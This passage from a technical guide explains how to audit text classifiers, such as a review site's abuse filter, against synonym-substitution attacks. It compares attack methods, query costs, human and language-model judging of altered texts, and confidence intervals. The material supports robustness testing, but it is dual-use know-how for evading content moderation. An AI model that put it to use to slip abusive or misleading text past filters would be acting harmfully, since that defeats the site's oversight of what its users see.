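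Genetic search develops a population of rewordings at once, using mutation and crossover. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) describes both operations in an early version of the method, which Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018. Mutation replaces a word with the synonym that most lowers the correct label's score. Crossover combines two rewordings by picking the word at each position at random from one or the other. If one version of the film review contains "pleasant" and another contains "amusing", crossover may produce a version with both.

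Alzantot's attack also uses a language model to exclude words that don't fit the context. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), this removes 65% of the candidates on average, and PWWS has no such filter. Comparing the two attacks therefore partly measures the effect of the filter.

The evidence on whether genetic search is stronger is mixed. Singh and colleagues' GAversary reduced BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE reduced it only to 36.5%. But GAversary changed more of the words than BAE (20.7% against 13.7%), needed about twice as many queries (133 against 63), and has no part-of-speech or similarity limit. Jin and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction on IMDB, where TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% of texts and changed 5.1% of the words, while Alzantot's genetic attack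 succeeded on 97.0% and changed 14.7%. Neither comparison held the constraints equal, so neither shows which search is better.

Beam search extends the greedy method by keeping several partial rewordings at each step. With a beam width of two, it could continue from both the "pleasant" and the "nice" versions of the film review. The BeamAttack program that Fazla and colleagues extended takes candidate words from RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT, and can also delete words. It collects several successful rewordings and returns the one closest in meaning to the original, as scored by an automatic measure.

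This thoroughness requires many queries. Against BERT on hyperpartisan news, BeamAttack succeeded on 100% of texts with an average of 4,328 queries, and BERT-ATTACK on 96% with 648. The extra queries mostly produced texts closer to the originals, with an automatic similarity score of 0.86 against 0.64. Against an adversarially trained RoBERTa propaganda classifier, they also raised the success rate, with BeamAttack succeeding on 97% of texts using 10,287 queries and BERT-ATTACK on 32% using 118. In a small test on 30 of these propaganda texts, a beam width of 10 already succeeded on 93% with 531 queries. A width of 20 succeeded on all of them with 1,334, and a width of 100 needed 16,500 to find somewhat closer texts. Even so, human judges who rated a sample of BeamAttack's output found that few texts kept their meaning.

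### Query costs

TextFooler's cost for a text of $n$ words is

$$Q = 1 + n + \sum_j c_j,$$

where $c_j$ is the number of candidates that pass the filters for the $j$-th word it tries to replace. In the film-review example, this is 1 + 11 + 5 + 4 = 21. Real attacks usually cost more, as Jin and colleagues' averages for BERT show.

| Texts | Average words | Average queries per text |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 20 | 166 |
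| News items (AG News) | 43 | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 827 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 1,134 |
| Long articles (fake-news data) | 885 | 4,403 |

TextFooler deletes each word in turn before it replaces any, which takes almost 900 queries for a long article. A long article also needs more replacements to change the classifier's decision. TextFooler changed roughly 3 words in an average film-review sentence and roughly 100 in an average article, and each replacement required testing further candidates.

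The number of queries an attack needs also depends on the classifier. On IMDB, TextFooler needed 524 queries per text against a convolutional network and 1,134 against BERT, although the texts were equally long. Applying the same query limit to both can therefore stop more attacks on the classifier that is harder to fool, and exaggerate how much more robust it is.

In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that TextFooler, attacking BERT on Yelp reviews, succeeded on 32% of texts with a budget of 200 queries, 63% with 400, and 80% with 600. Larkspoon's cap of 500 would probably cut off many attacks that could have succeeded on reviews of similar length. The auditor should therefore report separately how many attacks ran out of queries and how many ran out of words to replace, because only in the second case did the classifier withstand everything the attack could try.

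### Attacks that see only the decision

Without scores, TextFooler has almost no basis for ranking words, because deleting one word from a rejected review rarely changes the decision. The label-only attacks that Guo and colleagues compare replace random words with random synonyms until the decision changes, then try to bring the text closer to the original while keeping the new decision.

Guo and colleagues' own attack, LBA, first restores as many original words as it can. In each later round, it picks one of the positions that the random start changed and proposes another synonym there. Before spending a query on the new version $x'$, it estimates how promising that version is:

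$$\pi(x') = A(x') \cdot Q(x', x).$$

$A$ is higher for positions that have often been among the changed words in earlier successes. $Q$ rates quality by comparing $x'$ with the original text $x$. It gives half its weight to a reduction in changed words, a quarter to sentence similarity, and the rest to grammar and fluency. LBA then compares $x'$ with its current version $x^*$ by calculating an acceptance rate,

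$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi(x')\,g(x^* \mid x')}{\pi(x^*)\,g(x' \mid x^*)}\right),$$

where $g$ adjusts for how close each version is to the original. LBA submits the new version only if $\alpha$ exceeds a random number, so it occasionally tries an unpromising candidate too. Unlike a greedy search, it can return to the same position many times.

With 200 queries per Yelp review, LBA changed 8.2% of the words, compared with 17.2% for the best of four other label-only attacks. Its altered reviews were also more similar to the originals, with a similarity score of 0.93 compared with 0.86. All five attacks changed the classifier's decision on 97% of the texts because Guo and colleagues gave them the same random starting procedure.

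That 97% isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's 32% for the same budget. TextFooler had access to the scores, but it rejects any replacement that fails its similarity checks, while the random start filters synonyms only by part of speech. The comparison therefore doesn't show that hiding scores is useless. An auditor could make it fairer by applying the same similarity constraint to the final texts from both attacks.

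LBA's smallest budget is 50 queries for a film-review sentence, but Larkspoon allows only five rejected submissions a day. After five queries, LBA would often still be making random substitutions.

### Combining several attacks

Because each attack misses some rewordings that another would find, an auditor should run several, preferably with different word sources, and count every text on which at least one succeeds. Suppose TextFooler changes the classifier's decision on 120 of 200 reviews and PWWS on 100, with 70 reviews in both groups. Together they change the decision on 150 reviews, or 75%, although neither alone exceeds 60%. Averaging the two rates would understate the classifier's vulnerability, because an attacker can use whichever method works.

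The auditor should keep every successful rewording, even for a review that another attack has already flipped, because judges may reject TextFooler's version and accept the one from PWWS. The auditor should also fix the list of attacks in advance and use it for every classifier, because adding an attack can only raise the combined rate. The report should state the query budget for each attack and the total.

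OpenFact, an entry in a 2024 competition on fooling misinformation classifiers, combined several attacks of this kind. In Fazla and colleagues' comparison on hyperpartisan news, it scored 0.83 on BODEGA's main measure against the adversarially trained RoBERTa, while BeamAttack scored 0.67. On fact checking, BeamAttack scored 0.82 and OpenFact 0.80. OpenFact's developers did not publish its query counts, so its higher score on news may have required many queries.

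### Settings, seeds and versions

An attack's name does not fully specify it. TextFooler's released code has a lower limit on word similarity than the paper, according to TextAttack's source code, so it allows looser word substitutions. The released code also fails to divide the angle between two vectors by π in its sentence check, an error that makes the check much stricter. A threshold of 0.5 would allow an angle of up to 90 degrees with the division, but the limit without it is about 29 degrees, which corresponds to the cosine similarity of 0.878 that Hauser and colleagues list.

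Singh and colleagues' paper has a similar problem. Its text gives GAversary a population of 60 rewordings, while its table of settings gives 20. An auditor should save the actual configuration file along with the versions of the toolkit, the classifier and any model that supplies or checks words.

Genetic search and LBA make random choices, so the auditor should also fix and record the seed, the number that makes a program repeat the same random sequence. A few runs with different seeds will show how much the result depends on chance. If the auditor counts a text as flipped when any run succeeds, the budget for that text is the total across all runs.

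### When a failed attack looks like a robust classifier

A low success rate may mean only that the attack was weak. Jin and colleagues ran a version of TextFooler that chose which words to replace at random instead of ranking them, and kept the share of changed words the same. BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences was 68.3% under the random version and 11.5% under the full attack. On AG News, it was 80.8% and 12.5%. An auditor who had run only the random version might have recommended a very fragile classifier.

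The connection between the toolkit and the classifier can also fail. Before the classifier reads a text, a tokeniser splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the wrapper has to use the same tokeniser and settings as the live system. If it uses the wrong vocabulary, the classifier may receive gibberish and return almost the same score whatever the attack changes. If it cuts texts off early, replacements near the end never reach the classifier. Standard BERT reads at most 512 tokens, so a long article can be cut off even when the wrapper is set up correctly.

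Errors of this kind can also make a classifier look weaker than it is. Some tools split "don't" into two pieces and rejoin them with a space, which may change the score before the tool substitutes any synonyms. Test data can differ from live text in the same way. One AG News item that Singh and colleagues reproduce contains "#39;", left over from the code for an apostrophe. A live site might have converted that code to an apostrophe before classifying the text.

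The filters also have trouble with informal writing. In one of Fazla and colleagues' examples, an attack replaced a single hashtag in a Twitter thread, and the program that labels parts of speech split the new hashtag into three pieces. A part-of-speech filter could reject a harmless replacement for this reason, which would make the classifier look more robust than it is.

A few checks before the main test will catch most of these problems. The auditor can pass unaltered texts through the toolkit and confirm that their scores match those of the live system. Running the attack on a public model with a known result will show whether the attack works. The auditor can then attack about 20 of the site's own texts with the similarity constraints switched off and a large query budget. The success rate should rise sharply, and if it stays near zero, the auditor should look for a fault in the setup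 before concluding that the classifier is robust.

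## Checking that altered texts keep their meaning

When an attack changes a classifier's decision, the classifier has made a mistake only if the original label is still correct. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where it probably isn't. TextFooler changed a film review's praise from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative. Most readers would also call the altered review negative, so BERT's new label is not a mistake, although TextFooler counts it as a successful attack.

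A rewording can also change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. Suppose Larkspoon's filter rejects the review "Our waitress was an idiot and the soup was cold" for abusing staff, and an attack finds three versions that the filter accepts.

| Version that the filter posts | Still abusive? | Same meaning? | Valid example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our waitress was a fool and the soup was cold" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
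| "Our waitress was an idiot and the soup was unfriendly" | Yes | No | No |
| "Our waitress was an amateur and the soup was cold" | Probably not | No | No |

The filter probably should post the review that calls the waitress an amateur, since that criticizes her work. The version with unfriendly soup isn't a valid example, but Larkspoon should still worry about it because the filter posted an insult. The auditor should therefore record separately whether each altered text is a valid example and whether the filter made the right decision.

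In unusual tasks, swapping in a synonym can change the correct label even though the meaning stays the same. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" would change the correct label.

### Synonyms in the wrong sense

Many bad rewordings come from words with several senses. Chiang and Lee give the example "I highly recommend it", where "recommend" means to express a good opinion. WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for that sense, and "urge" and "advocate" for another, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. PWWS doesn't distinguish between these senses, so it could change the sentence to "I highly urge it".

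Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 AG News texts that fooled a BERT classifier after PWWS replaced a total of 26,600 words in them. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the original word as used in the text, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of that word. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb, which usually broke the grammar.

No person checked these replacements. A program predicted the sense of each original word, and WordNet supplied the synonyms for that sense. The program must have been wrong sometimes, and a synonym listed under another sense can still suit the sentence. The 75.4% is therefore better read as the share of replacements that are suspect, some of which may be fine, but it is too high for errors in this check to explain all of it.

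Automatic checks miss many of these errors. Chiang and Lee tested whether word similarity could separate right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms, and it scored 0.627, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Sentence similarity did no better, because replacing words with their opposites lowered it about as much as replacing them with synonyms. When they put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, LanguageTool, a widely used grammar checker, reported only 0.97 errors per text. An auditor therefore needs people to read the altered texts.

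### Judging one substitution at a time

Hauser and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge 100 individual substitutions from each of four attacks. The workers saw the original and altered passages one above the other, with the changed word highlighted and a few words of context. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning of the passage, with 5 meaning "somewhat agree". The share of substitutions that scored above 5 was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-ATTACK and 3% for BAE.

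Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every substitution in it is valid. They estimated the share of valid attacks as

$$\hat{p}(\text{valid}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{p}(i)\, v^i,$$

where $\hat{p}(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that changed exactly $i$ words, $N$ is the largest number of words an attack may change, and $v$ is the share of substitutions that the workers accepted. If $v$ is 0.24, a text with one changed word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8% with two changed words and 1.4% with three. With a required score of 5, the formula gives about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, with the other two attacks in between. This is the basis for the claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid.

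Raising $v$ to the power $i$ assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues concede that they aren't, since each change affects the ones that follow. But they argue that the formula is more likely to overstate validity than understate it, because they expect readers to be less willing to accept a text with several changes, even if each change would be acceptable alone. They also point out that all the attacks except PWWS choose their final substitution to maximise sentence similarity, so the last change tends to be milder than the earlier ones.

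The point about the last change supports their argument only when a text has several changes. Suppose workers accept 10% of first changes and 40% of last ones. A text with two changes is then valid 4% of the time, but the formula uses the average rate of 25% and gives 6.25%. A text with one change has only a last change, so the formula gives 25% instead of the true 40%. This error matters because texts with one change probably make up many of the valid examples.

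The formula would also understate validity if good substitutions cluster in the same texts. In the extreme case, where each text's substitutions are either all good or all bad, TextFooler's valid share could be near 24% rather than 4%. Most of its examples would still fail, but the 96% to 99% failure estimate depends on an untested assumption, and an auditor shouldn't apply it to another classifier.

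### What stricter constraints leave

Morris and colleagues asked judges to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes to a text preserved its meaning. TextFooler's texts scored 3.28 on average and those from Alzantot's genetic attack scored 2.70, both well below the 4 ("agree") that they consider the minimum. Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to find similarity thresholds that would produce better texts. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, searches like TextFooler but requires a word similarity of at least 0.9 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and rejects any change that LanguageTool flags as ungrammatical.

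| Texts | Meaning score, TextFooler | Meaning score, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

A more thorough search helped only slightly. Morris and colleagues ran a genetic search on the film-review sentences under the same constraints, and it succeeded on 12.0% of them, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's greedy search. It also used 4,432 queries per text instead of 27. Removing the word-similarity threshold had a much larger effect, raising the success rate on Yelp reviews from 5.3% to 74.6%.

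BERT may not withstand 95% of valid attacks on Yelp reviews because, as Hauser and colleagues object, thresholds this high also exclude substitutions that their workers accepted. High thresholds also favour changes to a word's form over true synonyms, since forms of the same word tend to lie closer together in the embedding. Chiang and Lee noticed that TFAdjusted often just changes a verb's form and that LanguageTool often misses the resulting error.

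Some of the surviving examples are very convincing, however. One film review advises readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack, and BERT correctly labelled it negative. After TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films", BERT labelled it positive, even though the review was still clearly negative.

### Labels survive more often than meanings

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, report results that seem to contradict Hauser and colleagues. They asked annotators whether altered texts kept their original label. The annotators said yes for 80% of the AG News texts and 69% of the film-review sentences altered by TextFooler. The figures were 82% and 83% for CLARE, which can insert and merge words as well as replace them, and 87% and 93% for the paper's own SP-Attack, which replaces a single word.

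Most of the gap comes from whether people were asked about a text's label or its meaning. A review usually contains several clues to the writer's opinion, so a bad substitution can change the meaning of one statement without hiding whether the writer liked the film. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked about both label and meaning in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* Their 378 participants read short film and service reviews, some unaltered and some altered by one of nine attacks. They labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, which was not significantly below the 88.78% for unaltered texts. But when they compared TextFooler's texts with the originals, they rated how well the meaning was preserved at only 2.47, on a scale where 2 meant "somehow" and 3 meant "almost".

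The results for TextFooler from all four studies show how much the question matters.

| Study | What the judges saw | Question | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | Two short passages, changed word highlighted | Does the change preserve the meaning? | 24% of substitutions above 5 out of 7 |
| Morris and colleagues | Original and altered text | Do the changes preserve the meaning? | 3.28 out of 5 |
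| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Original and altered text | Does the altered text preserve the meaning? | 2.47 out of 4 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Altered or unaltered text alone | Is it positive or negative? | 85.9% correct |
| Xu and colleagues | Altered text | Does it keep the original label? | Yes for 80% (news) and 69% (film reviews) |

How the texts are shown to judges also matters. Hauser and colleagues argue that workers comparing two long documents that differ by a few words won't look for the differences and will call the documents similar. Morris and colleagues likewise warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", since people may say yes just because most of the words match. Neither group tested this by showing judges the same texts with and without the changes highlighted, but their concern is a good reason to highlight the changes.

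The judges also need some context. When Hauser and colleagues showed them only the original word and its substitute, 21% of PWWS's substitutions scored above 5, but only 13% did when the judges also saw the context. For example, "urge" looks like a reasonable substitute for "recommend" on its own, but not in the sentence. TextFooler's figure hardly changed (22% without context and 24% with it).

The attacks also differ in how many words they change. SP-Attack changes only one, so its texts can't contain more than one bad substitution. Almost half of TextFooler's film-review examples in Xu and colleagues' test also had only one changed word. Hauser and colleagues' formula penalises texts with many changes most heavily.

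Label ratings of altered texts need a baseline from unaltered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants disagreed with the dataset's label on 11% of unaltered texts, so the attack may not have caused all the failures in Xu and colleagues' label check, which 31% of film-review sentences failed. But in some tasks the label depends on a single phrase. In *AdvExpander* (2020), workers labelled pairs of questions after a TextFooler attack, and their accuracy fell to 71.5%, mostly because of poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". An auditor therefore shouldn't use a validity rate measured on another task, even for the same attack.

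### Whether readers would notice

An altered text can keep its meaning and label and still read as if a machine had edited it. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study thought that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the unaltered ones. They suspected this of 86.8% of the altered texts they found least clear and 25.5% of those they found very clear.

A yes-or-no question may exaggerate how suspicious readers are. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, used a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Film-review sentences averaged 2.05 before alteration and 2.42 after, across four attacks including one that misspells words. If scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, readers suspected 27% of the altered sentences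 and 17% of the originals. If every score above 1 counts, the figures are 71% and 61%. The difference is 10 percentage points either way, so an auditor can learn more by comparing altered texts with unaltered ones than from the suspicion rate alone.

Whether an altered text looks suspicious matters more for fake reviews than for abuse, so the auditor should record suspicion separately and not treat a text as invalid because of it, unless the scope statement says otherwise.

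### A protocol for human judges

The following procedure combines the better features of these studies.

1. Mix the altered texts with unaltered ones and show each text alone. Include acceptable reviews as well as abusive ones, or the judges will soon learn to answer "abusive" every time. Don't tell them which texts an attack has altered or what the classifier decided.
2. Ask for the label first, using the site's own rules. Larkspoon's judges would read its definition of staff abuse and then say whether the review breaks the rule. If suspicion is within the scope, ask about it next.
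3. Once a judge has finished labelling, show pairs of original and altered passages with every change highlighted. Use texts that this judge has not yet seen, because someone who has read the original can no longer judge the altered version blind.
4. Ask whether the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Add a few pairs with an obvious change of meaning to catch judges who aren't reading carefully.
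5. Collect at least three answers to each question for every altered text, and apply a rule fixed before the test. One reasonable rule accepts a text as valid if most judges give it the correct label and its average meaning score is at least 4.

The judges' ratings of the unaltered texts show how much disagreement comes from the labelling rules. Suppose the judges call 90% of Larkspoon's unaltered abusive reviews abusive, but only 72% of the altered ones. The substitutions explain the 18-point drop, while the other 10 points reflect disagreement that existed before the attack. The same ratings will later help correct the attack success rate for validity.

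The judges should know the language about as well as the site's readers do. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that native speakers rated meaning preservation lower than people with limited proficiency did. All judges should also receive the same instructions. When Tonni and colleagues told annotators that most of the sentences were computer-altered, the average suspicion score rose from 2.35 to 2.60.

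The auditor should report how far the judges agreed. For labels, a standard measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance. For ratings on a scale, Tonni and colleagues measure how far the judges are from their median:

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \left|\tilde{k}_i - k_i^c\right|,$$

where $C$ is the number of judges, $k_i^c$ is judge $c$'s score for text $i$, and $\tilde{k}_i$ is the median score. If three judges give 2, 4 and 5, the median is 4, the distances are 2, 0 and 1, and $\delta_i$ is 1. With three judges and a five-point scale, it can range from 0 to 1.33. Tonni and colleagues' average was 0.61, and all three annotators agreed on only 43 of 315 sentences. With that much disagreement, a single judge's opinion of a text is worth little.

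### Language models as judges

An audit can produce thousands of altered texts, and a language model can judge them far more cheaply than people can. There is little evidence on whether it reaches the same verdicts. Tonni and colleagues asked GPT-4 for suspicion scores and concluded that it was better at detecting altered text than at predicting how suspicious people would be. GPT-4's scores were still useful as one input among many. Their best predictor combined several hundred features with the text itself, and its predictions correlated at 0.515 with the human scores, where 1 would be perfect.

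Labels may be easier for a model to judge. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label texts altered by LBA and four other label-only attacks, and asked ten volunteers to do the same. For film-review sentences altered by LBA, GPT-4o gave the correct label 66.2% of the time and the volunteers 70.4%. For full-length film reviews altered by LBA, the figures were 91.9% and 90.6%. Across all five attacks on both datasets, the model's average stayed within 4.2 percentage points of the volunteers'.

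GPT-4o and the volunteers labelled different texts, so their similar averages don't show that they agree closely. The texts GPT-4o labelled came from attacks with a smaller query budget and therefore tended to be further from the originals. Even when the texts are the same, similar averages don't show agreement on individual texts. If a model and a person each accept 70 of the same 100 texts, they could agree on as few as 40.

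GPT-4o's answers also show that a text can get the correct label even when its meaning isn't fully clear. GPT-4o correctly labeled 87.4% of LBA's altered news items, close to its 89.4% on the originals, but reported full understanding of only 15.5% of the altered items. Guo and colleagues give no such figure for the original items, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty came from the attack.

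The same substitution can mislead both the classifier and the model that judges labels, since large language models are also vulnerable to synonym attacks, as *CluCERT*'s example showed. If both models label an obviously positive review negative, the review's true label will seem to have changed, and the audit will reject a valid example. The audit would then miss the weaknesses that the two models share and make the classifier look more robust than it is. The judge should at least be a different model from the classifier and from any model that proposed the replacements.

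GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones may do better. To check this, an auditor should have people judge a random sample of the texts the model judged, including some that it rejected. The auditor can then report how often the model accepted a text that people rejected, and the reverse. If the model makes few errors of either kind, it can judge the remaining texts. Otherwise, it is still useful for deciding which texts people should read first.

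### Checking validity during the search

An attack usually stops at the first altered text that changes the classifier's decision and passes the automatic constraints. If people later reject that text, the auditor has no valid example, even though the attack might have found one if it had continued.

Suppose Larkspoon's filter gives the review about the waitress a score of 0.93. Replacing "idiot" with "amateur" lowers the score to 0.55, and replacing it with "fool" lowers it to 0.78, both below the threshold of 0.80. If the attack returns the version with "amateur", the judges will reject it and the audit will record no valid example, even though the filter would also have posted the version with "fool". Removing invalid examples only at the end can therefore make a classifier look stronger than it is.

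One remedy is to apply better checks at every step, as TFAdjusted does. Tonni and colleagues added a limit to TextFooler's search on how suspicious a text was predicted to look, then compared 23 of the new texts with TextFooler's usual output. In 18 of the 23 pairs, most judges thought the new version looked more human. The sample was small and chosen from texts where TextFooler had done badly, but it shows that a check inside the search can lead to a better rewording, not just reject a poor one.

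Another remedy is to keep searching after the first success. SP-Attack collects up to 50 versions that change the decision and returns the one with the best combination of similarity and fluency. An auditor could keep the best ten versions of each text and show them to judges, one at a time, until the judges accept one. The extra queries count towards the budget.

Judging more versions of a text also gives the judges more chances to accept an invalid one. If they wrongly accept 5% of invalid versions and their errors are independent, a text with ten invalid versions has about a 40% chance of having at least one accepted. A second group of judges should therefore check each accepted version without knowing that the first group accepted it.

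The auditor should have people judge the final texts, or at least a random sample of them, without relying on the automatic checks used during the search, because a search tends to find the cases that its checks miss. TFAdjusted's wrong verb forms, for example, survived largely because LanguageTool failed to detect them. A language model could have the same problem. If it checks every candidate, its mistakes will be overrepresented in the final texts, so its error rate on a random sample of candidates will understate its error rate on the final texts.

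## Scoring the results and stating their uncertainty

Once the judges have finished, the auditor has to turn several counts into figures the site can use. In an invented audit at a review site larger than Larkspoon, the auditor draws 500 reviews at random from those that staff have confirmed as forbidden, and the filter catches 450. An attack on those 450 flips the filter's decision on 180. Judges read a random sample of 120 of the 180 altered reviews and accept 48 as valid examples.

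| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (share caught before the attack) | 450 / 500 | 90% |
| Attack success rate | 180 / 450 | 40% |
| Accuracy under attack, counting every flip | (450 − 180) / 500 | 54% |
| Share of sampled flips that judges accept | 48 / 120 | 40% |
| Estimated number of valid examples | 180 × 0.40 | 72 |
| Valid success rate | 72 / 450 | 16% |
| Accuracy under attack, counting only valid examples | (450 − 72) / 500 | 75.6% |

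If the site counted every flipped review, it would conclude that the attack cuts the share of forbidden reviews its classifier catches from 90% to 54%. If it counted only the valid examples, the share would fall to 75.6%. That second figure is slightly too high, because it treats the other 108 flipped reviews as caught, and a longer search might have found valid versions of some of them.

### What each measure hides

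The attack success rate leaves out the 50 reviews that the filter missed before the attack. Accuracy under attack includes them but doesn't separate them from the reviews that the filter missed because of the attack. A filter that catches only 60% of forbidden reviews and loses a tenth of those to the attack also has 54% accuracy under attack. The auditor should report clean accuracy next to either figure.

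Papers also differ in the denominator. Dividing the 180 flips by all 500 reviews gives 36%, and counting the 50 earlier misses as successes too gives 46%. The usual definition, as in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025), counts only texts that the classifier $f$ labelled correctly before the attack $A$:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of texts with } f(x) = y \text{ and } f(A(x)) \neq y}{\text{number of texts with } f(x) = y}.$$

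A classifier built on a large language model may refuse to answer. *PivotAttack* (2026), a paper on a label-only attack, leaves refused texts out of its counts. An auditor should instead find out what the site does with a refusal. If the site sends the review to staff, the attack has not got it posted.

The share of words changed usually covers only successful attempts, so a weak attack that fools the classifier only on the easiest texts can appear to need few changes. Guo and colleagues therefore left an attack out of their quality comparison if its success rate was more than 20 percentage points below the others'. The share also depends on text length, since one changed word is 5% of a 20-word sentence but under 1% of a 150-word review. It also gives a harmless synonym the same weight as a deleted "not".

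Queries per success can be calculated in several ways. Suppose the 180 successful attacks in the invented audit took 120 queries each on average, and the 270 failed attacks each used their full budget of 500, for a total of 156,600 queries. The average is 120 for successful attacks and 348 for all attacks, but the total comes to 870 queries per flip and about 2,175 per valid example. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) cites an estimate that social media sites let a user submit 10 to 100 posts a day. At 100 a day, 870 queries would take almost nine days from one account, while 120 would take a little more than one day.

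### The interval around 16%

A different 500 reviews, or a different 120 for the judges, would have given a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval shows how much. If the auditor repeated the whole audit many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Here, $n = 450$ is the number of reviews attacked, $s = 0.40$ the attack success rate, $m = 120$ the number of flips judged, and $a = 0.40$ the share accepted. The valid success rate is $sa = 0.16$, and its standard error is approximately

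$$sa\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{ns} + \frac{1-a}{ma}} = 0.16\sqrt{\frac{0.6}{180} + \frac{0.6}{48}} \approx 0.020.$$

The interval from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it is roughly 12% to 20%. The same method gives an interval of about 71% to 80% for the share of forbidden reviews still caught. If the judges also read the other 60 flips and accepted the same share, the first interval would narrow only to about 13% to 19%. To narrow it much further, the auditor would have to attack more reviews.

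This formula relies on a normal approximation, which works badly for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred items. If judges accept 2 of 30 examples, the formula gives an interval from −2% to 16%, which includes impossible negative values. The exact binomial interval runs from 0.8% to 22%.

Neither interval allows for mistakes by the judges. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of such mistakes on attack success rates. The same reasoning applies to validity:

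$$a = tv + u(1 - v),$$

where $v$ is the share of flips that are truly valid, $t$ is the share of valid examples that the judges accept, and $u$ is the share of invalid ones that they accept. With $t = 0.9$ and $u = 0.1$, an acceptance rate of 40% means that 37.5% of the flips are valid, and the valid success rate is 15%. But if the judges accept 30% of invalid examples, only about 17% of the flips are valid and the rate drops to 6.7%. Judges' labels for unaltered reviews give a rough idea of $t$, and the pairs with an obvious change of meaning give one of $u$. The estimate of $u$ will probably be too low, because most invalid examples are less obvious.

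When a language model does most of the judging, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends prediction-powered inference, which estimates the model's bias from a smaller sample that people also judge. Suppose a model accepts 1,100 of 2,000 altered reviews (55%). In a random sample of 120 of these, the model accepts 69 (57.5%) and people accept 48 (40%). The model is 17.5 points too lenient, so the simplest corrected estimate is 37.5%. This correction is needed even when the model and people agree closely. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, uncorrected verdicts were most likely to produce a false finding when several standard measures showed "almost perfect" agreement.

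### One attack and zero successes

The 16% estimates how often this attack, with its particular word source, constraints and query budget, finds a valid example. Success rates on a single classifier vary widely between attacks, so another attack could do far better. An adversarial example may exist even when an attack fails to find one, which is why Xu and colleagues treat their own estimates of how many decisions single words can flip as bounds. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, allowed up to 512 rounds of 256 candidates each and found that smaller budgets could make models look more robust than they were. The interval of 12% to 20% accounts only for sampling error, not for these limits of the attack.

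Even if an attack never succeeds in testing, its true success rate remains uncertain. If that rate is $p$, the chance of no successes in 300 independent attempts is $(1-p)^{300}$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is 0.99%, so the 95% upper limit is about 1%. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the limit for 520 attempts as 0.57%. Each limit applies only to the attack the auditor ran and to texts like those in the sample.

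The 300 attempts must each target a different review. An attack that tries 500 versions of one review counts as one attempt, because each version builds on the last. Kaur makes the same point about human testers who adapt each probe to the previous answer. Similar texts also carry less information than the same number of independent texts. To account for this, Kaur divides the number of texts by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is now the number of texts in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. Larkspoon plans ten random rewordings of each of 300 acceptable reviews. With a correlation of only 0.1, those 3,000 texts carry as much information as about 1,580 independent ones, and the correlation between rewordings of one review is probably higher.

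A failed attack is also weak evidence of robustness if the attack rarely succeeds against anything. If an audit procedure breaks 90% of fragile filters and 10% of robust ones, failing to break a filter raises the odds that it is robust by a factor of nine. If the procedure instead breaks 85% of robust filters, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur therefore recommends measuring a procedure's success on a system known to have the weakness.

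### The BODEGA score

BODEGA's main score multiplies three factors. For an original text $x$ and an altered text $x^*$, Przybyła and colleagues define

$$\text{BODEGA}(x, x^*) = \text{Con}(x, x^*) \times \text{Sem}(x, x^*) \times \text{Char}(x, x^*).$$

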